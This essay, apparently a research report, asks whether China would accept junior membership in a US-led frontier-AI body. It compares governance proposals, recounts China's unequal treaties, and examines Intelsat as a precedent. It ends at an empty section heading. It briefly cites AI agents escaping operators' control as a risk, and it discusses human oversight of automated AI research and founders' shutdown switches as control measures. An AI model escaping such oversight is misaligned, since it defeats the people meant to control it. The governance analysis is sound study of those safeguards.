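# Whether China would accept junior membership in a US-led AI body

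## What proposals for a US-led AI body would offer China

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lead in building them, while Chinese developers compete with cheap or free models that anyone can download. Between 2024 and 2026, executives, lawyers and philosophers proposed several plans for an international body to govern or build frontier AI, nearly all with the United States at the head. Some plans would make China a member or shareholder, others might admit it later, and one would have the members withhold chips from it. All but one of the plans would give China less than the founders.

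The case for an international body starts from dangers that cross borders. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe describes two: people may use future models to make biological weapons, and AI agents acting with little supervision may escape their operators' control. A government that regulates alone may lose companies and talent to laxer states, and if lax rules in one country can lead to a global catastrophe, every country has a reason to want common ones. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes further and makes the case for governments to jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. If one joint project had a monopoly, its members could slow down at dangerous moments without fear that a competitor would overtake them, and no single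 country would control the result.

China complicates every proposal for a US-led AI body, whether it joins or not. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. O'Keefe's plan relies on the supply chain for advanced chips, where the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value, and O'Keefe concedes that the plan would be much weaker without China if China built its own chip industry. Forethought compares a coalition of democracies with a United Nations project and lists fewer concessions to authoritarian states as an advantage of the coalition, and a greater chance that China stays out and races or fights as a disadvantage. Junior membership for China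 looks like a way to limit both the concessions and that risk, provided that Beijing would accept it.

### Four rights a junior member may lack

A junior member of an organization has fewer rights than its leading members. Junior membership can take quite different forms, and in an AI body four rights matter: votes and vetoes, access to models and chips, freedom from one-sided inspection, and a part in writing the rules.

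Votes are the most familiar of these. Many organizations give each state one vote, while others weight votes by each member's financial share. Where important decisions need a supermajority, a minority with enough votes can block them. If two thirds must agree, for example, blocking takes more than one third of the votes. A member with a smaller share can argue and vote, but it cannot block a decision on its own.

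A seat in a US-led AI body would not by itself guarantee access to the technology. In June 2026, the US government barred all non-Americans from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to suspend them for every customer to comply. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, reported the alarm this caused in Europe and Canada. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Evidently, even a close American ally can lose the technology on Washington's order.

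Any organization that limits AI development needs some way to check on its members, so a member can hardly expect to avoid inspection entirely. It can reasonably demand reciprocity, with American data centers open to inspectors on the same terms as Chinese ones. A state's part in writing the rules depends mostly on when it joins. Founding members draft the charter before the organization opens and often keep special rights afterwards, whereas a state that joins later has to accept the existing charter. A body can grant any one of these rights without the rest. For example, a late entrant might have full votes under rules it did not help write, and a shareholder might receive profits from a company whose best models it is not allowed to use.

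### OpenAI's calls and the G7 coalition

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already arguing for a US-led coalition in July 2024. His aim then was to stop authoritarian governments, such as Russia and China, from overtaking the United States in AI, which he warned they intended to do (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI had changed its position by May 13, 2026, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that it would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member. He spoke hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane's model for the body was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards, works against the spread of nuclear weapons and includes China. One way to set up the body would be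 to connect the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, with other governments' AI safety institutes, which study and test AI models.

No other proposal from an AI company names China as a member so plainly. But Lehane's reported remarks include no voting rule, terms of access or system of inspection, and "led by the US" could mean anything from a chairmanship to a veto. CAISI is part of the American government, so if the body ran through it, that would largely determine who writes the rules before any charter did. It was also unclear whether Washington wanted such a body, since White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

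Five weeks later, two of OpenAI's competitors proposed a US-led coalition with no place for China. At a closed lunch on June 17, during the summit of the G7 group of rich democracies in Évian-les-Bains, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged that such a coalition shape international AI rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports, citing anonymous sources, that Amodei wanted members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models and to trade chips and critical components among themselves, excluding China. Quartz (2026) gives a milder version, in which members would coordinate limits on chip exports to China. Both versions would restrict China's access to chips. Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitment.

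The G7 governments also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). Nobody had invited China, whose foreign minister called on the same day for an AI organization open to all countries. The participants were not all democracies, however. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) lists Egypt, which is not a democracy, alongside Brazil, India, Kenya and Korea as taking part in the G7's discussion of a US-led framework.

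Altman had argued for an international forum at the same lunch, and he made the case publicly in the *Financial Times* on July 1. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a US-led body of government representatives and independent experts that would set standards, analyze capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules". On its face, the offer is open to China, which could obtain American technology by following the forum's standards. Altman did not reserve it for allies, and he cited the IAEA as evidence that rival powers have managed to govern a dangerous technology together.

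The sponsors would be unlikely to invite an authoritarian state such as China to draft the standards, though it could perhaps follow them. Two weeks after Altman's article, Lehane described the international framework as one "built on democratic values" and tied it to a US-led "democratic AI stack", meaning the whole chain of technology from chips to models. Inspection would be an even harder problem. Inspectors can walk around an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, as SiliconANGLE notes, but companies train models inside data centers that outsiders can barely see into. A forum would therefore need intrusive checks to enforce its rules, and Altman's outline leaves open whether American companies would face the same checks as Chinese ones.

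Enforcement can also be added to standards later. Analysts at Brookings, a Washington research institute, urged the G7 to accept the companies' offer only if the standards were enforceable, and pointed to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body against money laundering. Compliance with its recommendations is nominally voluntary, but a country that ignores them is blacklisted in the financial markets. A similar AI body could impose its standards on China without making it a member.

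OpenAI's next plan, of September 21, asked for a good deal less. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* again calls on the United States to lead. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, sets out, the work would build on the safety institutes of Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom, with CAISI and national industry bodies doing the standard setting. China is not on the list. The standards would cover three areas:

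- progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take on more of the work of developing their own successors
- human oversight of automated AI research, including which processes should trigger immediate human review
- the classification and reporting of incidents, with common levels of severity

OpenAI stressed that these would not be licenses or approval requirements, that each government would decide whether to put them into its own law, and that they should not favor particular countries. China would lose little under this plan, because it would face no inspection or penalty and could adopt as much or as little as it liked. It would also gain little, because it would have no seat in the network and no promise of access.

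China would not write the standards, and that may matter more than the modest language suggests. In the same month, OpenAI said it would press for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". A government that adopts such a standard from abroad lets others define when its own laboratories should halt.

Washington and Beijing were meanwhile considering a dialogue in which neither would be the junior member. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had just discussed an arrangement in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be a national security risk.

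### A club of chip suppliers and a company with foreign shareholders

The companies' calls don't specify most of the four rights, but O'Keefe's essay specifies more of them. Members of Chips for Peace would make three commitments: to regulate their own frontier developers to a common safety standard, to share the benefits of AI widely, and to use mainly export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop nonmembers from undercutting the first two commitments. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core. O'Keefe would open membership to most states that accept all three commitments, but doesn't decide whether non-democracies could join. At first the arrangement might look much like COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western states coordinated export controls against the communist bloc.

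If China were admitted, the inspection terms would be better for it than the proposal's origins suggest. The same rules would apply to every member: experts from the central organization would inspect them, as the IAEA's do, and members would also assess one another. But O'Keefe adds that the most influential members, such as the United States, would use intelligence, diplomacy and law enforcement beyond their own borders to detect and correct lapses. Members would therefore be treated less equally in practice. A state that fell short would risk expulsion, and with it the loss of frontier chips and software.

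How much that threat would matter to Beijing depends on what China could get by staying out. If China depends on foreign chips, it has much to gain from joining and much to lose from expulsion, but the members can manage without it. If it has its own advanced chips, it could undermine the whole arrangement, and O'Keefe thinks the members might then have to admit it, even though it would no longer need what they had to offer. O'Keefe wants the poorer states that would receive benefits to help shape the package from the beginning, but the essay gives China no such role in writing the rules.

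In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI under the law of the host country, most likely the United States, with shares open to investors worldwide. This would not require a new international organization. Bostrom would encourage even strategic rivals to invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any single country.

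An investor's share of the profits in such a company could differ from its share of the votes. Bostrom sketches three classes of shares with equal rights to profit but, for illustration, 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class. The others might be open only to citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI, with the 1,000-vote shares going to key parties as founders. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which 90 carry one vote, nine carry ten votes and one carries 1,000, for a total of 1,180 votes. If China held 20 of the one-vote shares, it would receive 20% of the profits and cast 1.7% of the votes. If it signed the framework and held all nine ten-vote shares and eleven one-vote shares instead, it would still have less than 9% of the votes.

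The United States would also keep its powers as host to forbid the company to release a product, stop the development of more advanced models, or restrict sales abroad. Bostrom proposes safeguards for foreign owners, including American pledges not to nationalize the company or force foreigners to sell, and data centers spread over several countries to make expropriation harder. These safeguards protect property but do little for a state worried about its security. Bostrom accepts that China might well run its own AGI project even if it had invested heavily and trusted the pledges. At most, he expects that shareholding at present might make a rival's own effort somewhat smaller or less urgent.

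### "Intelsat for AGI" in numbers

The research organization Forethought has worked out terms in enough detail to test them with arithmetic. Its plan, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and letting the United States run everything else from day to day. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, so the percentages illustrate its reasoning and are not anyone's negotiating position.

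China could join as a non-founding member. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% together. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, split half equally and half by population. Non-founders could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy equity too, but only countries would vote.

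Votes are weighted by equity. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions need two thirds, and under the draft treaty these include choosing the company that builds AGI, setting constraints on the AI's values, releasing models, excluding a would-be member, and amending the treaty.

Suppose China bought the entire 23%, the most that is for sale. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, so this share would cost $230 billion. The voting calculation depends on whether the states holding the reserved 10% could vote. Forethought gives votes in proportion to equity, which suggests that they could, but it also treats influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, which suggests that nonmembers could not. The table shows the result both ways, with the third column leaving out the reserved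 10% and treating the other 90 points as the whole vote.

| Voting together | Share if the reserved 10% votes | Share if it does not | Effect on a major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 57.8% | Can block, cannot carry |
| China alone | 23% | 25.6% | Can neither block nor carry |
| United States and other founders | 67% | 74.4% | Can carry without China |
| China and other founders | 38% | 42.2% | Can block the United States |
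| United States and China | 75% | 83.3% | Can carry without other founders |

If all votes are cast, China would fall more than ten percentage points short of the third it needs to block a major decision. The founders' 67% is a third of a point above the two-thirds needed to pass one. Even if every state with a share of the reserved 10% sided with China, together they would hold 33%, just short of a blocking share. China's own share of the reserve, a little under one point at its present population, would not change this, because the founders would draw on the reserve too. China would therefore need support from at least one founder to block a major decision. With 67%, the founders could also amend the treaty and so change the terms of China's membership over its objection.

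Still, the purchase would have some value, and the other founders might welcome it more than Washington would. Their 15% is too small to block anything by vote, but together with China's 23% it would be enough. If companies bought the shares instead, those shares would not count in votes, and the US share of the remaining votes would rise. Once companies held 22 of the 23 points, the United States would have 52 votes out of 78, exactly two thirds, and could carry major decisions by itself.

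Forethought's main text includes a safeguard that its draft treaty omits. A major decision would need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, as well as two thirds of the votes. Four founders could then block the United States without China's help, and the United States and China could not push a decision through against the other founders. China would have no vote among the founders however much equity it bought, because buying equity would not make it a founder.

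As a member, China could buy frontier chips and would receive profits in proportion to its investment. But only the founders would hold pieces of the encrypted model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), host the project's data centers, and control the switches that can shut them down. Forethought includes these safeguards so that the United States cannot seize the project, but China would control none of them. Every member would need the project's approval and oversight for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Approval of training runs is not on the list of major decisions, so the American majority could apparently grant or refuse it alone. The founders would settle the rules before inviting others, although Forethought calls the treaty an interim arrangement and wants a definitive one within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

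### Good standing, and the place of Taiwan

Under Forethought's proposal, refusing to join would still change China's position, because nonmembers are treated according to whether they are in good standing. A country is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above the 10²⁷ threshold without permission and has not carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It gets a share of the equity, paid access to some of the project's models over the internet, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that the project will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other nonmembers get none of this, and members cut off all AI-related trade with them. Forethought mentions China and Russia as possible targets of the cut-off when it discusses which countries chip suppliers should refuse to serve.

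Good standing is in effect a third option for China, below junior membership. China would stop its own frontier training and accept some form of verification, and the members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether it had passed. If it kept training its own frontier models, it would face the embargo and have no promise about its sovereignty. Forethought intends this penalty to encourage countries that do not want to join to meet minimal safety standards anyway. China's choice would depend heavily on how much an embargo would hurt, and therefore on how far it can supply its own chips and whether the members would really give up their trade with it.

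Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to raise the chance that China will take part, and the draft treaty invites Taiwan to join later under the name "Chinese Taipei". If a place in the chip supply chain earns a founder's seat, no one has a better claim than Taiwan, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips, by O'Keefe's figure. China is not on the list either, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. The proposal therefore makes a concession to Beijing about Taiwan's status but not about China's own. If both joined, China and Taiwan would belong to the same class of members.

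### A draft with two leaders

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, is the exception among these designs. The United States and China would lead the coalition together, as the initial members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement and can later admit other powers. Scher and colleagues do not want anyone to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely, so their body would restrain development, whereas Forethought's would carry it out. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Forethought's threshold, and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

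Under the draft, China would have all four rights. It would sit on the council from the start, help set the rules, and face the same limits on chips and training as the United States. Because neither government trusts the other, each could verify compliance by its own means as well as through the coalition. All other countries would be junior members, including Britain, Japan and the others that Forethought would make founders.

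Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that most frontier AI development takes place in the two countries, no halt can work without both, and a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. They admit that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Forethought's plan avoids giving up the lead by keeping the majority in American hands, so the US would have to persuade Beijing to pay for a minority share.

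## The unequal treaties and what Beijing means by equality

To many people in China, a minority share under an American majority would probably recall the "unequal treaties", the Chinese name for agreements that foreign powers imposed on China from 1842, often after defeating or threatening it. The treaties gave those powers rights in China that China did not have in their countries, and the system lasted a century. Chinese leaders still define equality between states largely by contrast with it, and Beijing uses the language of sovereign equality in its AI diplomacy. The evidence is mixed on whether the comparison would decide Chinese policy.

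### How the treaties worked

Britain obtained the first of the treaties by winning the Opium War. The Treaty of Nanjing of August 1842 allowed British merchants to live and trade in five ports, including Canton (Guangzhou) and Shanghai, and gave Britain the island of Hong Kong. Columbia University's *Treaties of Nanjing and Wang-hea* (1997) reprints the main articles, which also made China pay six million dollars for opium its officials had confiscated and twelve million for the cost of the British expedition. British troops stayed on two other islands until China had paid and opened the ports. The emperor could no longer decide alone where foreigners did business, and later treaties opened many more ports.

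Under the Treaty of Wanghia, which the United States obtained in 1844, China could change its schedule of customs duties only with American consent. The unequal treaties kept China's duty on foreign goods at a uniform 5 percent. Dong Wang recounts in *The Dissemination of International Law and the Study of the Unequal Treaties* that Guo Songtao, China's first minister to Britain and France, noted that Western countries charged much more, as much as 100 percent on some goods. China needed diplomacy even to collect the full 5 percent, and a conference text in *Directory and Chronicle 1931* (1931) shows eight other governments agreeing with China to revise its import duties so that they actually came to that rate.

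Wanghia also entitled Americans to any advantage that China might later grant to another country. Most-favored-nation clauses like this are common in trade agreements, but the United States promised China nothing similar. Other powers could also claim whatever one of them extracted from China. China therefore could not win one power's help by offering it a special privilege, and it could not easily take a privilege back while any other power still held it.

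Americans who committed crimes in China faced trial only by their own consul, under American law. Dong Wang illustrates this arrangement, called extraterritoriality, with a 1929 raid on Shanghai's gambling dens in which police arrested some 300 people of several nationalities. A Chinese court sentenced about 160 Chinese defendants, some to 50 days in prison and others to fines of $200 to $450. The British court had to use a law from the time of Henry VIII to convict anyone, and only bound the defendants to stay away from such places. The Spanish court cautioned its nationals and let them go. Two Russians, whose country had given up its privileges in 1924, went before the Chinese court and got 50 days in jail and a $200 fine.

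Arab traders in Chinese ports were allowed to live under their own law as early as the Tang dynasty, according to The China Project's *A long war won*, and European states had once granted one another the same privilege. Two Chinese jurists of the period, Liu Shishun and Zeng Youhao, argued that these older grants were a convenience and did not surrender sovereignty. They objected that Western governments were ending the practice among themselves while imposing it on China, Japan, Siam and Turkey, whose citizens had no such rights in the West. They considered a foreign privilege unequal if the host country received no corresponding privilege in return.

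Foreigners also ran the office that collected the duties. The British, American and French consuls improvised it in Shanghai in 1854, and it grew into the Chinese Maritime Customs Service, which was formally a branch of the Chinese government but had foreigners in most senior posts. *Legal Order from Disorder* (2026), Li Cao's post on the academic blog ante, rejects the view that the service was simply an instrument of imperialism. Robert Hart, its longtime head, resisted British interference but also sidelined the Chinese superintendents, and the service became a model for later reforms of the Chinese administration. China gained a well-run customs service in which its own officials had little say. An AI body that worked well under American management could put Beijing in a similar position.

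### How China got its powers back

China recovered these powers piecemeal. Its 1921 agreement with Germany was the Chinese Republic's first formally equal treaty with a European great power. In 1926 the government in Beijing canceled its treaty with Belgium unilaterally, and Belgium took the dispute to the international court in The Hague. Before the court ruled, a new Nationalist government in Nanjing signed another treaty, under which Belgium would give up its consular courts only as China gradually opened its interior to foreign people and capital.

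Lucas Brang, in a companion article for ante, finds similar bargains in many of the "new treaties" of 1921 to 1946. China got equal terms on paper, but often had to make economic concessions in return. The Nationalist government defended these bargains as a necessary evil. The jurist Zhou Gengsheng thought formal reciprocity merely disguised foreign domination, because Chinese industry was too weak to compete under identical rules. Chinese lawyers were thus already divided over whether equality meant equal wording or a fair result, and the government accepted equal wording.

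The wording of later treaties did improve. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty Regulating Tariff Relations* (1928) restored China's "complete national tariff autonomy", though the English text would prevail if the two versions differed. The U.S. Government's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Republic of China* (1943) gave the English and Chinese texts equal authority. In it, the United States gave up its courts in China, its rights in the foreign-run settlements at Shanghai and Amoy, and the rights it had gained in 1901 after the Boxer uprising. An accompanying exchange of notes ended the treaty ports and the special rights of American warships. Britain signed a parallel treaty on the same day, January 11, 1943. Some foreign control remained, however. An American became acting head of the customs service that same year, and Hong Kong remained British until 1997.

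### From slogan to doctrine

The oldest treaties had been in force for some eighty years before "unequal treaties" became a political slogan. In 1919 and 1920, Soviet Russia promised to give up the tsars' privileges in China. The Nationalist leader Sun Yat-sen welcomed the offer enthusiastically, according to Chiculture, a Hong Kong educational site, and then called for China to abrogate the treaties. The Nationalists and the Communists, allies from 1924 to 1927, both took up the phrase. Dong Wang's *The Discourse of Unequal Treaties in Modern China* (2003) describes how it became a national symbol. More than a dozen books soon had it in their titles.

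The two parties shared the slogan but also competed over it. In *China's Unequal Treaties*, Dong Wang argues that rival forces told and retold the history of the treaties to strengthen their own claims to legitimacy. They often demanded far more in speeches than they achieved through diplomacy. In May 1931 all 500 delegates to a convention in Nanjing rose to demand the immediate abolition of the treaties, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Unequal Treaties*, but the American and British courts stayed for another twelve years. *被“废除不平等条约”遮蔽的北洋修约史(1912~1928)*, a Chinese history of treaty revision, concludes that both parties won public support by calling for abrogation, but that patient renegotiation did much more to restore China's sovereignty.

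After 1949 the People's Republic turned the grievance into a doctrine. The Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China and India first set out in a 1954 agreement, include "equality and mutual benefit" as well as respect for sovereignty and noninterference in internal affairs. Wang Tieya, China's most prominent international lawyer, explained that under this doctrine states have equal legal standing despite their differences in size and strength, which protects the weak against the strong. On this reading, China could accept that the United States has better AI models and more chips, but it would object to a charter that turned this lead into a permanently higher legal rank.

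### The UN seat of 1971

The United Nations offered China a very different way into an institution that others had designed. On October 25, 1971, the General Assembly voted by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognize the People's Republic as the only lawful representative of China and to expel the delegates of Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taiwan. Beijing accepted a Charter that the wartime Allies, including Chiang's government, had drafted. But the seat came with permanent membership of the Security Council and a veto. Beijing also knew it could block any change to the Charter, because all five permanent members must ratify an amendment.

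The United States proposed giving the People's Republic the Security Council seat, and with it the veto, while Taiwan's government kept a place in the General Assembly. Beijing announced in advance that it would stay out on those terms. This suggests that China might join an AI body late if it got the highest rank, but that Taiwan's status could still keep it out. Forethought's plan ranks both China and Taiwan below the founders, so Beijing could object both to its own rank and to Taiwan's status.

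The UN seat also shows how far Beijing's practice differs from its doctrine. The Charter proclaims the sovereign equality of all members but gives only five of them a veto, a legal privilege that Beijing has never offered to give up. In practice, its demand for equality means that no state should rank above China, though many may rank below it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would meet that demand because it provides for joint American and Chinese leadership.

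### National humiliation in the classroom

Chinese schools now teach the treaties as part of a "century of humiliation" that began with the Opium War and ended with the Communist victory of 1949. This emphasis is fairly recent. On June 9, 1989, days after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests, Deng Xiaoping told military commanders that the Party's biggest mistake of the past ten years had been in education, and that it had not told people enough about what China was like in the old days.

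In *National Humiliation, History Education, and the Politics of Historical Memory*, Zheng Wang (2008) traces the campaign that followed. In August 1991 the authorities ordered schools to revise their teaching of modern history within three years. New textbooks published in 1992 emphasized foreign invasion and Chinese suffering, whereas schoolbooks under Mao had emphasized class struggle and China's victory under Communist leadership. Modern Chinese history became a required high-school course of 99 class hours, compared with 60 for the electives in ancient and world history, and even science students had to study it for the university entrance examination. In 1995 the government named a hundred national sites for patriotic education. Forty commemorate conflicts with foreign countries, including seven for the Opium Wars.

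The grievance is older than the Party. Chinese writers were already discussing national humiliation before the last dynasty fell in 1912, and Zheng Wang points out that people also learn about the invasions from their parents and grandparents. The campaign made this resentment a fixed part of the curriculum and used it to justify the Party's rule by teaching that only the Party had been able to end the humiliation.

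### Whether the memory binds leaders or serves them

The history of this teaching is a reason to doubt that the memory binds anyone. William Callahan, whom Zheng Wang cites, found that China's National Library has no record of a new book about "national humiliation" between 1947 and 1990. According to a book review from the USC U.S.-China Institute, Mao's government even suppressed writing about the Nanjing Massacre, in which Japanese troops killed huge numbers of Chinese. His successors revived the memory when Communist ideology no longer persuaded people. In 2001 Jiang Zemin, then the Party's leader, told its eightieth-anniversary meeting that the Party had abrogated the unequal treaties, although Chiang's Nationalist government signed the treaties of 1943. If leaders can suppress the memory, revive it and change its facts, they can presumably also present a junior seat as a triumph.

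Zheng Wang agrees that the Party uses history as a tool, but argues that doing so now constrains the Party itself. Once an idea is part of curricula, examinations and official routines, it can shape policy even if the people in charge no longer believe it. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, about 100,000 protesters converged on the US embassy in Beijing. In such crises, the government has to satisfy its own nationalists as well as the foreign government, and Wang thinks a restrained response would have failed at home. Because the Party bases its claim to rule on having ended China's humiliation, any rival could accuse a leader who signed a treaty visibly placing China below the United States of accepting humiliation again.

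This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from sudden crises. Zheng Wang names three things that often activate the memory: an emergency, Chinese suffering, and a dispute with a country that has wronged China before. Slow talks over a charter would usually involve only the last. The risk might be greater after China had joined, for instance if foreign inspectors demanded entry to a Chinese data center, or if Washington cut off a model overnight as it did in June 2026. Zheng Wang also does not try to measure how much the campaign strengthened nationalism. Most of the protesters of 1999 and 2005 were students and people in their twenties, which fits the theory, but students had also led the protests of 1989, before the campaign began. He observes, too, that China's diplomacy grew more cooperative in the 2000s, while the lessons in humiliation continued.

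On this evidence, the memory of the unequal treaties probably makes visible subordination politically riskier for a Chinese leader without ruling it out. Refusals alone don't show how much riskier. A government that cared only about its material interests would also turn down a bad offer, and it might well cite the Opium War to get a better one. Acceptances are more informative, especially where the terms were plainly unequal and the gains large. If leaders signed such terms, controlled the news and suffered no damage at home, the memory is mostly a tool they can use. If they lost influence because of the deal or had to reopen it, the memory constrains them. Chinese critics' attack on the trade concessions of 1999 is one case of this kind. Records of private meetings would also help, because officials who worry about public anger when no foreigner is listening are probably not doing so to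 bargain.

The most direct test would compare what Beijing gives up to improve an agreement's appearance with what it gives up to improve its substance. Forethought's plan is unequal in both respects. Every Chinese newspaper reader would see the title "non-founding member", while the founders' exclusive control of the shutdown switches would attract much less attention but matter far more in a crisis. If Beijing bargained hardest over the switches, material interest would adequately explain its conduct. If it offered to leave the switches with the founders in return for a founder's title, that would be strong evidence that the memory of the unequal treaties affects its decisions independently of material interest.

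## Minority shares in Intelsat, the IMF and the World Bank

China joined three US-led bodies in which it held a small share of the vote: Intelsat in 1977, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in 1980. Forethought named its plan for AGI after Intelsat, a satellite organization. In the IMF and the World Bank, the United States has a veto and China does not. China had not been defeated in a war or forced to join. The People's Republic had not helped draft any of the three charters and accepted them largely as they stood, though it insisted that Taiwan's government give up its seat.

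### Intelsat under an American majority

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how it used that lead. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with three presidential appointees among its fifteen directors, to build a global satellite system with other countries. In 1964, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, eleven countries formed Intelsat. They signed only interim agreements, under which Comsat both cast the American votes and managed the system.

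Each member's votes in Intelsat depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They included long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Guam, and the American share came to about 60 percent. Each new member reduced the founders' shares in proportion, but newcomers could never hold more than 17 percent between them, and the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. Comsat, the American member, could therefore block any decision. It could not pass fourteen kinds of important decision alone, because these required 12.5 percent of the votes beyond its own. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after sixty days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so with their support the United States could overrule European opposition on these matters after sixty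 days.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that their technology was not good enough, so they bargained as a bloc instead. They accepted American control at the start in return for a commitment to negotiate permanent terms later. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better deal within a few years.

Intelsat's permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971), took effect in February 1973. It capped any member at 40 percent of the votes on the Board of Governors. Important decisions needed either two thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors, however few votes those governors held. The United States could have blocked decisions under the first rule alone, but the second meant it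 needed at least three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking anything. In the two larger bodies, one for governments and one for telecommunications operators, each member had one vote. Intelsat's own staff were to take over management from Comsat by 1979.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. Washington had kept the founding talks away from the United Nations, partly because it feared that Moscow would delay them and partly because the developing countries there would have wanted one vote per state. Most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, so Moscow had little need for a global network. In 1971 it founded Intersputnik with eight allies, giving each member one vote, but the system remained tiny. McDaniel and Day, in *INTELSAT and communist nations' policy on communications satellites*, thought the two camps were unlikely to reach an accommodation. By the 1980s, however,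 the Soviet Union was using Intelsat's satellites as a customer and sending observers to its meetings, and according to *Soviet Space Cooperation* it showed interest in full membership in 1985. Moscow lost little by refusing a seat because Intelsat sold its services to nonmembers.

### What China gained and conceded in 1977

China began using Intelsat as a customer in 1972, the year of President Nixon's visit, and became its 98th member on August 16, 1977. COMSAT's magazine *Pathways* (1977) reported that China then had three earth stations, two near Beijing and one near Shanghai, and was operating 23 full-time circuits.

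Those 23 circuits would have given China a very small share. A member's investment share followed its use of the satellites, with a minimum of 0.05 percent. The OECD's *The Reform of International Satellite Organisations* (1996) explains that Intelsat recalculated the share every year. A single Intelsat satellite of the period could carry several thousand telephone circuits, so China's use was probably a fraction of one percent of the total. But its share could grow with Chinese traffic, without a political decision by the other members. By 1988 China had representation on the Board of Governors.

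China could have used Intelsat for telephone calls without joining, because the treaty set the same charges for all users. Membership gave it part ownership of the system, a return on the capital it contributed, and a vote equal to America's in the two larger bodies. Membership also settled who represented China. In exchange, Beijing paid its share of the capital and accepted weighted voting on the board. It also had to consult Intelsat before using a separate satellite system for international traffic, although the assembly could only make recommendations. The treaty did not require China to limit its own satellite program or open it to inspectors, and China launched its first communications satellite in 1984.

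The United States still had more influence than the 40 percent cap on its votes suggests. In June 1977, weeks before China joined, the board decided that only Comsat could supply the technical services Intelsat would need after the management contract expired. But formal votes were rare. Joseph Pelton writes in *INTELSAT* that 95 percent of decisions were made by consensus. Pelton worked for Intelsat and was defending it, but the same essay describes a serious breakdown of that consensus in the 1980s, when the United States moved to approve private competitors to Intelsat, which the voting cap could not prevent. More than seventy countries sent letters and diplomatic notes protesting that it was acting unilaterally.

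Intelsat is weaker evidence that China would accept junior membership in an AI body than the name of Forethought's plan suggests. China joined Intelsat after the United States had lost its majority and agreed to give up management. The plan looks more like Intelsat's 1964 arrangement, since it gives the United States a majority now and promises to renegotiate later. The Soviet Union, America's rival at the time, never joined on those terms.

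### Quotas and the 85 percent rule

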